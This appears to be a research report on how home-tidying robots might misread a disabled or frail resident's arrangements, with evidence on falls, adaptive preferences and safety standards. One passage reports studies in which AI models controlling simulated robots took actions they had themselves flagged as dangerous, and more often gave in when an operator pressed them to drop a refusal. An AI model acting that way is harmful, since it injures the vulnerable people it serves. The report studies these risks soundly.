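A method that learns from the resident's own past arrangements is less likely to make this mistake, but it has no history on its first day. General-purpose AI models have an advantage because they were trained on a great deal of text about disability. Given the information that the resident was unsteady, such a model would probably leave the chair alone. But it may not have that information, since the resident may be embarrassed about the problem or unaware of using the chair. The poor scores for the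 simulated LowReach users are not reassuring.

### When the pattern is readable

Some impairments affect where a resident keeps so many things that a robot could recognise the impairment from the arrangement. Being unable to reach high shelves, for example, affects where a resident keeps plates, food, medicines and towels. Each placement might look odd on its own, but together they could suggest that the resident has limited reach.

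An empty high shelf above an overcrowded worktop is a more useful clue than a count of low objects, which isn't enough, as the example of the low mug showed. A carer who had used the lower surfaces only because they were closer would probably have started using the shelf once those surfaces were full.

In that invented example, treating all the low objects as one decision gave a probability of 0.19 that the resident could not reach higher. Suppose the chance of finding an empty shelf above a crowded worktop is 0.6 if the resident cannot reach it and 0.05 if the resident can. Finding one multiplies the odds that the resident cannot reach it by 12 and raises the probability to 0.74, if the shelf and the low objects are separate pieces of evidence. That leaves about a one in four chance of another explanation, such as a loose shelf.

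At 0.74, the robot has good reason not to fill the shelf, even though it doesn't know whether the resident uses a wheelchair or has a painful shoulder. If the low cupboards are empty too, the resident may have trouble bending, and the robot should keep everyday things at waist height.

A robot could look for a similar pattern in handholds, such as a line of sturdy furniture between the armchair and the bathroom with no gap wider than a person's reach. Audrey's chair by the front window was not part of any such line, so a robot would have had to see her lean on it to understand why it was there.

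## Arrangements that do not express a wish

Audrey chose to keep a chair at her front window. Other things stay where they are because the resident cannot move them, because somebody else put them there, or because moving them would take money or energy the resident doesn't have. RLSP and similar methods assume that the resident could have changed the room, so a robot using them may preserve something the resident would be glad to see gone.

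### Letters at the door

For *Frailty*, Coker, Martin and colleagues (2019) interviewed 22 community care staff in and around Cambridge, including nurses, social workers and occupational therapists. The staff began to form a view of a client before going inside, and one therapist could often identify the right house by its neglected garden. Staff took letters piling up at the door as a sign that the resident had trouble reaching the floor.

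In the households that Crabtree and Rodden studied, a letter in the porch meant that nobody had dealt with it yet. The same is true of a pile of letters that stays on the floor because the resident can't easily pick it up. The pile is good evidence of what the resident can do but almost no evidence of what they want, so a robot that learned a placement preference from it would wrongly leave the letters on the floor.

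A cold or dark room may not reflect what the resident wants. One therapist said some residents leave the lights off because they worry about money. Other staff described residents with dementia who forget to turn the heating on, or who trip the electricity and sit in the cold without realising. Nobody in these accounts likes a cold room, but a robot that learned residents' preferred temperatures from their thermostats would keep their rooms cold.

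These are the staff's interpretations, and Coker and colleagues did not check them with the residents. Letters also pile up when somebody is in hospital for a fortnight or is frightened of opening bills. But the staff don't rely on one sign. A psychiatric nurse often accepts a cup of tea to see whether the client can lift the kettle and find the milk.

Care workers can also make the opposite assumption. In *Home care workers' experiences of work conditions related to their occupational health*, they described the surroundings in clients' homes as reflections of the clients' personalities. This assumption is respectful and often correct, but a worker who applied it to the letters would leave them on the floor.

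### Money, landlords and missing help

*Domestic Practices of Clutter and Hoarding* (Hall, 2026), a sociology thesis, drew on tours and interviews in 17 cluttered Canadian homes. Several residents lived with layouts they had not chosen. Omar rents one floor of a converted house, where the living room has only one solid wall. His couch is too long for that wall and blocks a closet. Laura owns her house, but a previous owner built in a desk that she can't remove, and it has filled up with clutter. Keith keeps dressers of clothes in the hallway because water damage and mould have closed his bedroom, and repairs will be expensive. Donna is ready to part with the large furniture in her basement but has nobody she can call to carry it out.

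Omar's couch is where it is mostly because the house was divided badly. If all four walls of the room were free, a robot could infer something about his taste from the couch's position. Hall adds that renters are often reluctant to pay for improvements they would lose when they moved. Rules can also limit how people arrange their homes. According to *Harmonising artistic designs with private and collective notions of home*, residents of a dementia care facility could not rearrange furniture as freely as in their old homes, because staff needed room to clean and provide care.

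Some arrangements result from a lack of space. *The effect of dwelling size on the mental health* describes a teenager in a tiny home in Hong Kong who studies and eats on the upper bunk. A robot that found her books and dinner bowl there might conclude that she likes to eat in bed.

An adaptation can also result from a constraint. Dawn, another of Hall's interviewees, walks with a cane and can't use the laundry room in her building because the basement stairs are rickety. She goes to a laundromat instead, and keeps her basket and detergent near the front door so that she has less to carry through the apartment. She wants the basket there, but perhaps only while the stairs are bad. A reward function that gave points for a basket by the door would keep giving them after the stairs were repaired.

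A robot's arrival may itself remove a constraint. If the robot could carry furniture up from the basement, Donna would have an option she lacked when she left the furniture there, so its being there would be out-of-date evidence of what she would choose.

### Other people's choices

Leverton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia*, spent 100 hours observing home care workers with 17 clients in England. One client, Beatrice, had a bicycle blocking her hallway. A care worker who was away on holiday had left it there, and Beatrice had asked for someone to remove it. In another home, the dining table held bills for the family and notes for the care workers.

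Beatrice's wheelchair didn't fit through the door frames, so she could hardly have moved the bicycle out of the hall herself. A robot that counted the days it stayed there might conclude that she accepted it, but her request was better evidence of her wishes, however long the bicycle stayed.

Relatives may rearrange a home for the resident's own good. One resident, Betty, slept downstairs because her cousin had asked for her bedroom to be there, to keep her safe. When a care worker reminded her of this, Betty cheerfully compared it to a dog being locked out of its room. A robot that inferred her wishes from where she slept would have mistaken her cousin's preference for Betty's.

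Carers also arrange things for one another. In *The experiences of older individuals providing care to older dependents*, a woman in Spain said that when she put the incontinence pads away, her daughters couldn't find them, so she now keeps everything in the dining-room dresser. That is a sensible place, but a robot couldn't infer from it what the person she looks after would like to have in the dining room. Families in *Paid homecare worker support for people living with motor neurone disease* described kitchens and bathrooms becoming workplaces, and one relative felt that "nothing's your own".

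People may also keep something for the sake of the person who gave it to them or left it behind. In Hall's study, Andrea has a bathroom sink that her father bought and that she doesn't need. Laura stores her father's possessions because her family insists, although she believes he will never leave his care home. Both women care more about staying on good terms with their relatives than about the space. A robot would be wrong to throw the sink away or to find a better spot for it.

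Couples also disagree about how to arrange a home, and one partner's system can remain after the relationship ends. Keith disliked how his former wife sorted things, and after they separated he kept finding boxes she had hidden away. A robot that arrived then might have learned her system and applied it on his behalf.

### Hoarding and clutter

In 2013 the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* made hoarding a separate disorder. Earlier editions had treated it as a symptom of other conditions, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. The essay *Artifacts of order and disorder* criticises the diagnosis for relying on an idea of the "proper" use of a home and for assuming that objects have a true value which the hoarder fails to recognise.

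Clutter can cause serious harm. A psychiatric nurse told Coker and colleagues about a client who could not reach her bathroom or toilet because things blocked the way. The client was at high risk of falling, and was growing weaker because she no longer walked there.

Hall sees hoarding as part of a continuum of clutter, which builds up through ordinary activities such as shopping, storing and accepting presents when people have too little space, time or energy. Edith's home was full of boxes because burglars had jumbled her possessions more than a decade earlier, and she was still sorting them as her mobility and memory declined. Andrea, who has depression, puts things she wants to get rid of in her front closet, and has bought a screen to hide it from visitors. By contrast, Ryn had a reason for where she put every item in her stacks of jars, books and linens, though the stacks looked random.

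These cases make it hard to infer either illness or contentment from a pile. They are weaker evidence about severe hoarding, because Hall recruited people whose homes were cluttered rather than hoarded. The two views are also partly compatible, since a disorder can make an ordinary storage problem much worse.

A resident who hoards may be miserable in a room and still object to losing any single thing in it, so a robot that adds up her preferences object by object can misjudge what she wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives 1 point to keeping each of 400 objects and 100 points to being able to walk to the toilet. Sixty of the objects block the way, and removing them would raise her total from 400 to 440. But a robot that has only ever seen the route blocked may conclude that she doesn't care about being able to walk it and give that a weight of zero. It would then score her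 present home at 400 and the safer one at 340.

### Contentment in a poor home

A robot could ask whether the resident is happy with the home as it is, but the resident is likely to say yes. Wahl and Oswald describe a "residential satisfaction paradox", in which people report being satisfied with homes that are objectively poor for them. In a Spanish study, older people's opinions of their homes had a correlation of −0.36 with how much repair the homes needed, so the need for repair accounted for only about 13% of the variation in their opinions.

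*Factors Associated with Aging in Place among Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Korea* reports that 32.8% of older people lived in houses more than 30 years old, twice the share in the general population, yet the two groups' satisfaction scores were nearly the same, at 2.93 and 2.97. *Ageing Well in Small Villages*, a study of four Dutch villages, found no relation between older people's satisfaction with where they lived and how suitable they thought their homes were for growing old in.

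The state of the home still matters. *Housing conditions, satisfaction with housing conditions and life satisfaction of older adults* found that, among older people in Tanzania, better housing was associated with 1.43 times the odds of being satisfied with life, even after adjusting for how they felt about their housing.

In telephone interviews for *Why is Housing Always Satisfactory?* (Jansen, 2012), Dutch residents rated features of housing from 0 to 100, whether or not their own homes had them. Among people with the smallest living rooms, those willing to move gave a room of that size 41 points and those who wanted to stay gave it 58. Among people with four rooms, the two groups gave a four-room home almost the same score (74 and 75).

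Jansen concluded that most people's aspirations were realistic, so the gap between what they had and what they wanted was small. People also rated what they had more highly than others did, and this effect was larger when they would have preferred something else. Only 13% of those willing to move were 65 or over, and the survey targeted households with at least a standard income. It therefore can't show how strong the effect is among frail or poor residents.

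Philosophers call a similar pattern *adaptive preferences*. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines these as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is possible. Jon Elster introduced the concept through Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Disability and Well-Being*, 2026).

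Elster objects that the fox formed this preference without reflection and only because the grapes were out of reach. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, is concerned that the fox ends up settling for something worse. Suppose a resident who can no longer climb the stairs says she prefers sleeping in the living room. If she has thought it over and decided that life on one floor suits her, Elster's objection doesn't apply. Nussbaum's still might, for instance if the only bath is upstairs.

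In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader argues against defining adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy, because that definition encourages people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. She also takes seriously the possibility that a preference that looks adaptive is a sensible response to bad conditions. If nobody will pay for a stairlift, the resident may be right to sleep downstairs.

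In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) points out that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes a person without being irrational. The downstairs resident's contentment is a good reason for a robot to bring her clothes to the living room, but a poor reason for a public authority to refuse her a stairlift.

### Preference or need

When a resident's wishes conflict with their apparent needs, a robot has to prioritize one of them. Disability scholars have good reasons to distrust anyone who overrules contented people by saying they have merely adapted to their circumstances. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. Elizabeth Barnes argues that critics who dismiss this testimony assume that disability makes a life worse, when they need independent evidence for it. People also adapt to emigrating, marrying and having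 children, and the same standards should apply in all these cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

The evidence that disabled people are content is strong, though some scholars overstate it. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, refers to growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare as high as others do, and sometimes higher. Avram Hiller's 2023 review found that most studies put disabled people's welfare somewhat lower than others', but also found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives.

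Barnes's argument is especially strong for a robot that has learned mainly from the homes of non-disabled people, because it would have little independent evidence that an unusual arrangement was bad for the resident. But her argument supports believing what disabled people say, and a pile of letters is not testimony, so the argument gives a robot no reason to leave the pile on the floor.

The case for serving the need is strongest when somebody is in danger. If the client who couldn't reach her toilet had said she was content, her nurse would still have had a duty to look for a way to help. Being content also doesn't mean that a resident accepts a risk they don't know about, such as a frayed cable behind the sofa.

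Residents who understand a danger may decide to live with it. *Complicated Interactions in Home Care* (Einarsdottir, Snorradottir and colleagues, 2026) includes a Reykjavik nurse's account of a man who shouted that he would not have a hospital bed in his home. He may have been giving up some safety, but he was the one who would have had to look at the bed every day. The older people in *'I'm not just a number on a sheet, I'm a person'* also stressed the importance of keeping control over their surroundings.

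Carers feel the conflict as well. In the study by Leverton and colleagues, one relative trying to prevent falls thought "she sees me as like a jailer". A home care worker had learned to accept some falls, because "if they're not falling then they're not living". Earlier research cited in the study suggests that people with dementia prioritise independence, while their relatives prioritise safety.

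For most objects, the robot should follow the resident's stated preference, because a mistake does little harm and the resident knows more about the daily life around those objects. The case for overriding that preference grows stronger as the danger becomes more serious and immediate, and as the resident becomes less able to understand it.

Bernice, who was 89 and lived alone, barricaded her front door with a chair at night. The chair could delay an ambulance crew, but it may also have let her sleep. If a robot moved it while she slept, she would believe she was protected when she wasn't. A stronger lock and a spare key with a neighbour might let her feel safe and still let help in, but a person would have to arrange that with her.

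### One rug, five explanations

Suppose a robot finds a single rug on a bare bedroom floor, between the bed and the door. Care staff worry about rugs because people trip over them, but this risk doesn't explain why the resident has one.

| Explanation | Why the rug might be there | Further observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The resident gets up barefoot at night, and the floor is painfully cold | She steps onto it whenever she gets up, and puts down a towel when the rug is in the wash |
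| Habit | She unrolls it every morning to do her stretches | It appears at about the same time each day, and she will stretch on another mat if this one is wet |
| Display | It belonged to her mother, and she likes to see it | She keeps furniture off the pattern and straightens the rug before visitors come |
| Adaptation | She has low vision, and the dark rug marks the way to the door across a pale floor | She follows its edge, and hesitates or drifts off course when it is missing |
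| No wish | It came with the flat, and she can't lift it | She walks round it, or has asked somebody to take it away |

Nearly all of these observations require the robot to watch or listen to the resident. Two of them depend on what she does when the rug isn't there. A robot shouldn't remove the rug as an experiment, because she might fall, but it could watch what she does while the rug is being washed.

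The last explanation is easy to miss, because someone who can't lift a rug and someone who loves it will both leave it where it is. Asking the occupant might not settle the matter either, because after ten years she may say she is fond of the rug, and Jansen's results suggest this could be true even if she would never have chosen it.

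## How a misreading can harm a vulnerable resident

A robot that misjudges whether a resident wants a dark rug on her pale floor can hurt her by removing it or by leaving it in place. If the rug guides her across the room, she may walk into the wardrobe once the rug is gone. If she dislikes the rug and keeps catching her foot on its edge, preserving it keeps her at risk of falling.

People are more likely to notice when a robot wrongly moves something than when it wrongly leaves something in place. A resident who finds the walking frame across the room knows something moved it, but a frayed mat was there before the robot came, and few people would complain that the robot had left it alone. A manufacturer that learns from complaints will therefore tend to build a robot that changes too little. Such a robot would have left the telephone of the Japanese woman with Alzheimer's disease where it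 was a hazard.

A robot's actions can also bring back a hazard that someone has removed. Suppose a therapist persuades a resident who has fallen twice to take up the hall rug, and the resident leaves it rolled up in a corner. A robot that has seen the rug on the floor for months may treat the roll as out of place and lay it out again.

In a shared home, an arrangement that protects one person can endanger another. Keeping a husband's walking frame beside his chair may prevent him from falling, but his wife, who has lost most of her sight, may fall over it.

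Three invented cases show how these errors could end in an injury. Separate studies document some of the steps, and the rest is conjecture.

### A walking frame goes to the wall

A resident is dozing in an armchair, with a walking frame at an angle beside the chair's left arm. The robot moves the frame against the wall, three metres away. The resident wakes needing the toilet, pushes up from the chair, reaches left for the frame and falls.

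| Step | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the frame for a hazard | Older people name objects on floors among the causes of their falls | That a robot would apply this to a frame in use |
| It moves the frame despite knowing the risk | AI models controlling simulated robots often do things they have called dangerous | That they would do so with a walking frame |
| The resident gets up without it | Frail people often need something to hold when they stand or walk | How many would try to stand, and how many would wait or call for help |
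| The resident falls and is hurt | About a fifth of older people's falls need medical attention | Whether a fall after losing a frame is worse than average |

The robot would have had a sensible reason to move the frame. Cockayne and colleagues cite research in which older people identified objects on floors as an important cause of falls. A rule about keeping walkways clear, meant to prevent falls, could lead a robot to cause this one.

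A robot might recognise a danger and still act. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six AI models ordinary instructions in scenes where following them would cause harm. In one, somebody asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of episodes when they answered in a chat about an imagined robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the harmful episodes across all settings, they had flagged the hazard first.

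The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable increase. After an operator pressed them to reconsider a refusal, the models complied about twice as often when controlling robots as in chat. A relative who tells the robot a second time to get the frame out of the way might therefore succeed.

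A resident who stays in the chair avoids the fall but may be stuck there for hours, unable to reach the toilet or a drink.

According to Cockayne and colleagues, 5% of older people's falls lead to a fracture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots in 10,000 homes each move a walking frame once a month and that one move in 500 leads to a fall. Of the 20 falls that would happen each month, about four would need medical attention and one would break a bone, if they were as serious as other falls. At that rate, an average household could go for decades without such a fall, so a month's trial in one home would reveal almost nothing about the risk.

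### The tablets go into a cupboard

The robot finds packets of tablets beside a cup of tea and a plate of biscuits. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of how safely AI models carry out household tasks, includes instructions for drafting robot safety rules, which give storing food and medicine separately as an example of a correct rule because it prevents the user from swallowing medicine by accident. This is good advice in most homes, but here following it would lead the robot to put the tablets in a cupboard.

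Other tests could push a robot the same way. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models as robot controllers in 91 hazardous household scenes. In the poisoning scenes, which include placing medicine within a child's reach, the models caused the dangerous state in 61.1% of episodes. A developer who wanted a better score would train a model to keep medicines out of reach, which is right in a home with a toddler.

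The possible victims in these scenes are a human hand, a baby, a kitten and a puppy. The simulator registers harm when an object ends up somewhere dangerous, such as on a lit burner or next to a child, but not when an object is missing from where somebody needs it. A model could therefore learn to put every packet of tablets on the highest shelf, where some residents can't reach it, without losing points.

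The resident might then miss a dose because seeing the packet was their reminder. One participant in the Dutch study of key bowls forgot about keys she had put under her bed, so people might plausibly forget tablets they cannot see. The resident might also find the packet later, wonder whether they had already taken a tablet, and take another. Or they might climb on a chair to reach the cupboard, and therapists treat the way residents manage their medicines as a possible fall hazard. How often moving the packet would lead to any of these outcomes is conjecture.

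The harm also depends on the drug. Missing a vitamin tablet hardly matters, while missing an epilepsy tablet can bring on a seizure. A robot could read the name on a packet, but not if a carer has sorted the tablets into a box labelled only with the days of the week.

A robot can also cause harm by returning a resident's tablets to their usual place. Suppose the resident moves them from a stool to the mantelpiece because a two-year-old grandchild is coming. A robot that has seen them on the stool every day for a year might put them back there, within the child's reach.

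### A chair stops short of its place

A blind resident walks past the dining table several times a day, usually without a cane. The robot pulls out a chair to vacuum under the table, but its battery runs low and it returns to its charging station, leaving the chair half a metre out. That evening the resident walks into the chair.

The robot estimates fairly well where the chair belongs, but it wrongly treats a difference of half a metre as unimportant. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a position paper, points out that the physical world has no simple reset, so cancelling a task does not undo what a robot has already done.

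Pushing the chair neatly under the table could be just as harmful if the resident uses its back as a landmark.

The risk of falls among people with poor sight is well documented. In *A feasibility study to prevent falls in older people* (Waterman, Ballinger and colleagues, 2016), 43 sight-impaired people in north-west England completed six months of follow-up. All were 65 or over, and their average age at the start was about 81. They had 50 falls, of which 28 caused an injury, two of them serious.

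We can only guess how much a displaced chair would add to this risk. The therapist in the study most often identified outdoor steps and indoor flooring as hazards. But the study took place in 2012 and 2013, when these residents were unlikely to have a robot that moved their chairs.

### Harm without an injury

A resident may lose independence without falling. *Occupational therapy‐led environmental assessment and modification*, an Australian study, describes a vicious circle in which people become afraid of falling, avoid activity and then decline further. Someone who twice finds the walking frame missing might stop trusting that things will be in their place and get up less often. Their legs would then grow weaker, though the robot's records would show no accident.

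Changes to a home can upset a resident even when they make it safer. Some of the participants whom Waterman and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to part with familiar possessions or saw the changes as a threat to their independence. A few resisted changes they thought would make a room look worse, such as removing a hazardous rug. They could refuse because the therapist discussed each change with them first, but a resident has no chance to refuse when a robot tidies while they are asleep.

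Gitlin warns that even a helpful rearrangement can disorient a resident with dementia. The resident may also be unable to work out that the robot moved things. They might accuse a care worker of taking a purse that the robot put in a drawer, or decide that their memory is getting worse.

Relatives could make the same mistake. Suppose a robot fails to identify a man's glasses and puts them in the bread bin, where his daughter finds them. If she doesn't suspect the robot, she may take this as a sign that he can no longer live alone. This is conjecture, but it would be a serious consequence of a small error, and he might already have moved out by the time the robot's maker apologized.

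### What a picture of the room reveals

A picture of an empty room can reveal a resident's illness. A remote operator who saw a commode beside the bed or a packet of incontinence pads would learn a good deal about the resident. Tau's operators already see customers' homes through cameras, and a company that runs a robot's language model may receive the same images.

Some signs need more interpretation. Few operators would think much about a crowded worktop under an empty shelf, but software that has learned to recognise adaptations might record that the resident probably can't reach above shoulder height. A robot needs that information so that it doesn't move things onto the shelf. It therefore records more about residents' health as it gets better at protecting them from its own mistakes.

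Blurring faces and letters would not solve the problem, because the evidence is in the positions of the furniture and aids. Software could also hide the walking frame from the operator, but then the operator would have no reason to keep a path clear for it or to ask why the chair beside it faces the window.

How people would use information from a home robot is mostly conjecture. A landlord might use it to argue that a tenant could not cope, and a relative might use it in a dispute about a care home. Some residents avoid walking aids because they don't want to be seen with one, and they would probably mind a stranger seeing the aid in their home. A resident with dementia might agree to have a robot without understanding that a person could be looking through its cameras.

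### Trials of changing homes to prevent falls

A robot that moves things to prevent falls relies on the idea that a tidier home is safer. Researchers have tested a similar idea by having professionals find and remove hazards in older people's homes. Clemson, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community*, pooled the randomised trials for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Their search for trials ended in January 2021.

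The last column of the table shows the rate of falls in the group that received the changes divided by the rate in the comparison group, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A value of 0.74 means 26% fewer falls.

| Evidence | Who took part | Ratio of fall rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review, all home-hazard trials with this measure | 5,293 people in 12 studies | 0.74 (0.61–0.91) |
| Cochrane review, people at higher risk | 1,513 people in 9 studies | 0.62 (0.56–0.70) |
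| Cochrane review, people not selected for risk | 3,780 people in 6 studies | 1.05 (0.96–1.16) |
| OTIS, England | 1,331 people who had fallen or feared falling | 1.17 (0.99–1.38) |
| New Zealand trial | Older people with impaired sight | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) |

The changes helped people at higher risk of falling, including those who had fallen in the past year, had recently been in hospital or needed help with daily activities. For every 1,000 of these people, the changes prevented about 702 of the 1,847 falls that would otherwise have happened each year. People whom researchers had not selected for risk did not benefit.

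Changes to the home that reduce falls may not reduce serious injuries. The ratio was 1.00 (0.98–1.02) for people with fractures and 0.96 (0.87–1.06) for hospital admissions after a fall, though Clemson and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as low. Only two of the studies reported on harms, and neither found any. According to Evidently Cochrane, the reviewers stressed that future studies should report harms from changing the home, which is the information a robot's designer would need most.

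In OTIS, the English trial with the two-hour home visits, 57.0% of the people offered a visit and 56.2% of those receiving usual care fell at least once in the year after joining. The confidence interval for the rate of falls just includes no effect and is far from the 38% reduction that the Cochrane review found for people at higher risk. According to Cockayne (2021), many of the therapists' recommendations were never carried out. The University of York, whose researchers ran the trial, does not recommend therapist-led home assessment for people like those in the trial.

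It isn't clear why OTIS differed so much from the earlier trials. Its participants may have been less frail, since one fall or a fear of falling was enough to qualify. *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures*, a 2026 review, calls the recent results mixed and suggests that changing the home may not be enough without also treating problems such as weak muscles, poor sight or medicine side effects.

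The evidence for people with impaired sight is also mixed. The New Zealand trial found a large reduction in falls, which led Waterman and colleagues to try a similar programme in England in the VIP2UK study. A therapist dealt with hazards, for example by putting bright orange tape on the edges of steps. The 16 people assigned to this programme fell 2.32 times a year on average (1.40–3.62), compared with 1.58 (0.84–2.71) for the 16 who received social visits instead. A third group of 17, who had the same programme plus exercise, fell 2.22 times a year (1.31–3.50). The study was designed to test whether a larger trial was feasible and was too small to show whether the changes helped or hurt.

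The Australian study examined whether therapists in Queensland could make such assessments part of their ordinary work. The researchers audited 279 clients' records and found that 71% of the clients had fallen in the year before their assessment. The therapists did the assessments as they had been trained to and kept doing them after the project ended. The researchers write in their summary that this "likely helped reduce falls", but they base that on earlier trials, because their own study had no comparison group.

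These results weaken the case for letting a robot rearrange a home to make it safer. A therapist who has watched the resident move about and agreed each change with them may still fail to prevent falls, and a robot usually has less information. But the trials don't show that changing a home is dangerous. The OTIS researchers recorded no serious harm from the visits, though therapists made the changes with residents' agreement, so the result is only weak evidence about changes made without a resident's knowledge.

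Frail people who have already fallen benefit most from having hazards removed, but they are also the most likely to depend on an oddly placed chair. A robot can seriously harm them either by moving a support they rely on or by leaving a hazard in place. The trials offer even less guidance on residents with dementia, because most of those in the Cochrane review excluded people with cognitive impairment, as NZ Doctor notes.

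### What safety rules cover

The main international standard for robots like these is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers "mobile servant robots", which move around and do tasks such as handling objects, but excludes medical devices. Much of it concerns the robot's body and movements, with sections on batteries, sharp edges, stability, speed and collisions.

The definitions in ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, fit a collision better than a misplaced walking frame. A "safety-related obstacle" is something that can cause harm if it touches or collides with the robot. A robot is in a "safe state" when the robot itself does not present an impending hazard. By this definition, a robot that has put a resident's walking frame against the wall and returned to its charger is in a safe state, even though the resident is not safe.

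The standard does have a broader requirement that manufacturers identify the hazards of each design, giving particular consideration to eight matters, including wrong decisions by the robot and differences in users' physical condition. A careful manufacturer could conclude that this includes moving a frail person's walking frame. But none of the eight is specifically about an object left in a harmful place, so a less careful manufacturer could overlook it. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* illustrates bad decisions with a robot that carries people, which should check that its passenger is sitting properly before it moves.

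CORDIS's *Laying down the rules for safer wearable robots* describes an EU-funded study in which researchers concluded that the standard did not address safety sufficiently. They called for changes to its scope and its definition of hazards, among other things, though they focused mainly on wearable robots.

In June 2026 the revision of ISO's *Robotics* was a final draft awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition was still in force. The contents list of an earlier draft has sections on autonomous decisions, mental stress and data privacy, all relevant to a tidying robot. The headings do not show whether the revision will require manufacturers to consider where a robot leaves things.

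The revision may also affect how manufacturers comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from January 2027. The draft standard has an annex that relates it to the regulation's essential requirements, so manufacturers may come to use the standard to show that their robots comply. If the standard does not specifically cover misplaced objects, manufacturers would have to identify the problem under their general duty to assess risks.

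*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with hardware failures. Fewer dealt with standards or with ethical and social questions. *SafeCasa* (2026) examined a robot model's attempts to move kitchen objects and found that most of the unsafe ones involved dropping something or bumping into it. If safety is judged only by physical handling, a robot that gently puts a resident's tablets in the wrong cupboard would count as safe.

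The rules in *LEASH* (2026), a research system that checks what AI-controlled robots are about to do, come closer to covering such cases. They forbid a robot from releasing an object into a hazardous area and require it to keep poisons and choking hazards out of spaces meant for infants. These rules apply to where an object ends up, however smoothly the robot moved it, so they would stop a robot from leaving tablets in a cot.

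But the rules mostly concern putting something harmful near a person, whereas here the harm comes from the walking frame no longer being there. The closest rule bars the robot from acting when essential safety evidence is missing. It would protect the resident only if the robot realised that it needed to know who used the frame.

### Why such an accident would be hard to recognise

If the resident in the first case went to hospital with a broken hip, the hospital would probably record a fall at home by a frail person who was not using a walking frame. The resident may not know that the robot moved the frame, and a neighbour who finds them may put it back beside the chair. Nobody would have a reason to report an accident involving a robot, because the robot was at its charging station when the resident fell.

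A lack of reported accidents would be weak evidence that tidying robots are safe. People can see what happened when a robot knocks somebody over, so incident reports are more likely to include that than harm caused by a robot misreading how a home is arranged.

An investigator would need a record of where the frame was before and after the robot moved it, and of whether software or a remote operator made the decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists a lack of such data logs as an ethical hazard of robots. The logs would also have to go back far enough, because a resident might not need the missing object until days later. They would therefore contain a detailed history of the resident's home, including the signs of illness that the resident may least want anyone to see.

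## When a robot should ask, leave things alone or act

A robot that asked before moving a walking frame or a packet of tablets would make fewer dangerous mistakes. But it can't ask about everything, because approving the place of every cup and cushion could be as much work for residents as tidying the room themselves.

### What a question is worth

In the earlier example of the mug on the low surface, the probability that its place reflects the resident's limited reach was 0.19. That number was invented, as are the scores here. Suppose moving the mug to a high cupboard scores 1 point if the resident can reach it there and −100 if they can't, because they might climb on a chair to get it. Asking a question scores −0.5 because it takes the resident's time and patience. Leaving the mug where it is scores 0.

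- Moving it: 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 100 = −18.19
- Leaving it: 0
- Asking first: 0.81 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.31

Moving the mug is by far the worst choice, even though it would probably turn out fine. Asking is best, because the robot then moves the mug only if the resident can reach the cupboard.

If p is the probability that the resident cannot reach higher, asking beats leaving the mug alone when the expected benefit, 1 − p, is more than the question's inconvenience, 0.5. Asking beats moving the mug when the expected harm it avoids, 100p, is more than 0.5. The robot should therefore ask when p is between 0.5% and 50%. If p is lower, the robot should move the mug, because the risk is too small to bother the resident about. If p is higher, it should leave the mug alone without asking, because the resident will probably say no.

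The range depends on how much a mistake matters. If the penalty for a misplaced cushion is only 2 points, asking is better than moving it only when p is above 25%. At 19%, the robot should move the cushion without asking.

All this assumes that the resident's answer is correct. If the answer is wrong with probability e, whichever way the truth lies, asking is worth

(1 − p)(1 − e) − 100pe − 0.5

| Share of answers that are wrong | Asking is the best choice when p is between |
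|---|---|
| None | 0.5% and 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% and 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% and 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.7% and 4% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.9% and 1.4% |

With the mug, asking stops being worthwhile once more than about 1.6% of answers are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, the robot should not ask at any value of p.

Nearly all of the loss comes from residents who say they can reach the cupboard when they can't. A mistaken "no" loses only the 1 point of benefit. A robot should therefore accept a "no" straight away but check a "yes", for example by asking the resident to show from their chair how high they can lift an arm.

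### Systems that ask

Researchers have built systems that ask only when the answer could change what the robot does. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes one for putting groceries in a fridge. After the user gives two demonstrations, a language model writes five preferences that would each explain what the user did, and the system makes a plan for each. If one plan would do well enough under all five preferences, the robot follows it without asking. Otherwise, the system asks whichever of 20 yes-or-no questions is expected to reduce uncertainty most, uses the answer to update the probability of each preference, and checks the plans again.

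In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that asked no questions was right 35% of the time. Two methods that left the questioning to a language model were right 39% and 43% of the time, and both asked more questions than APRICOT.

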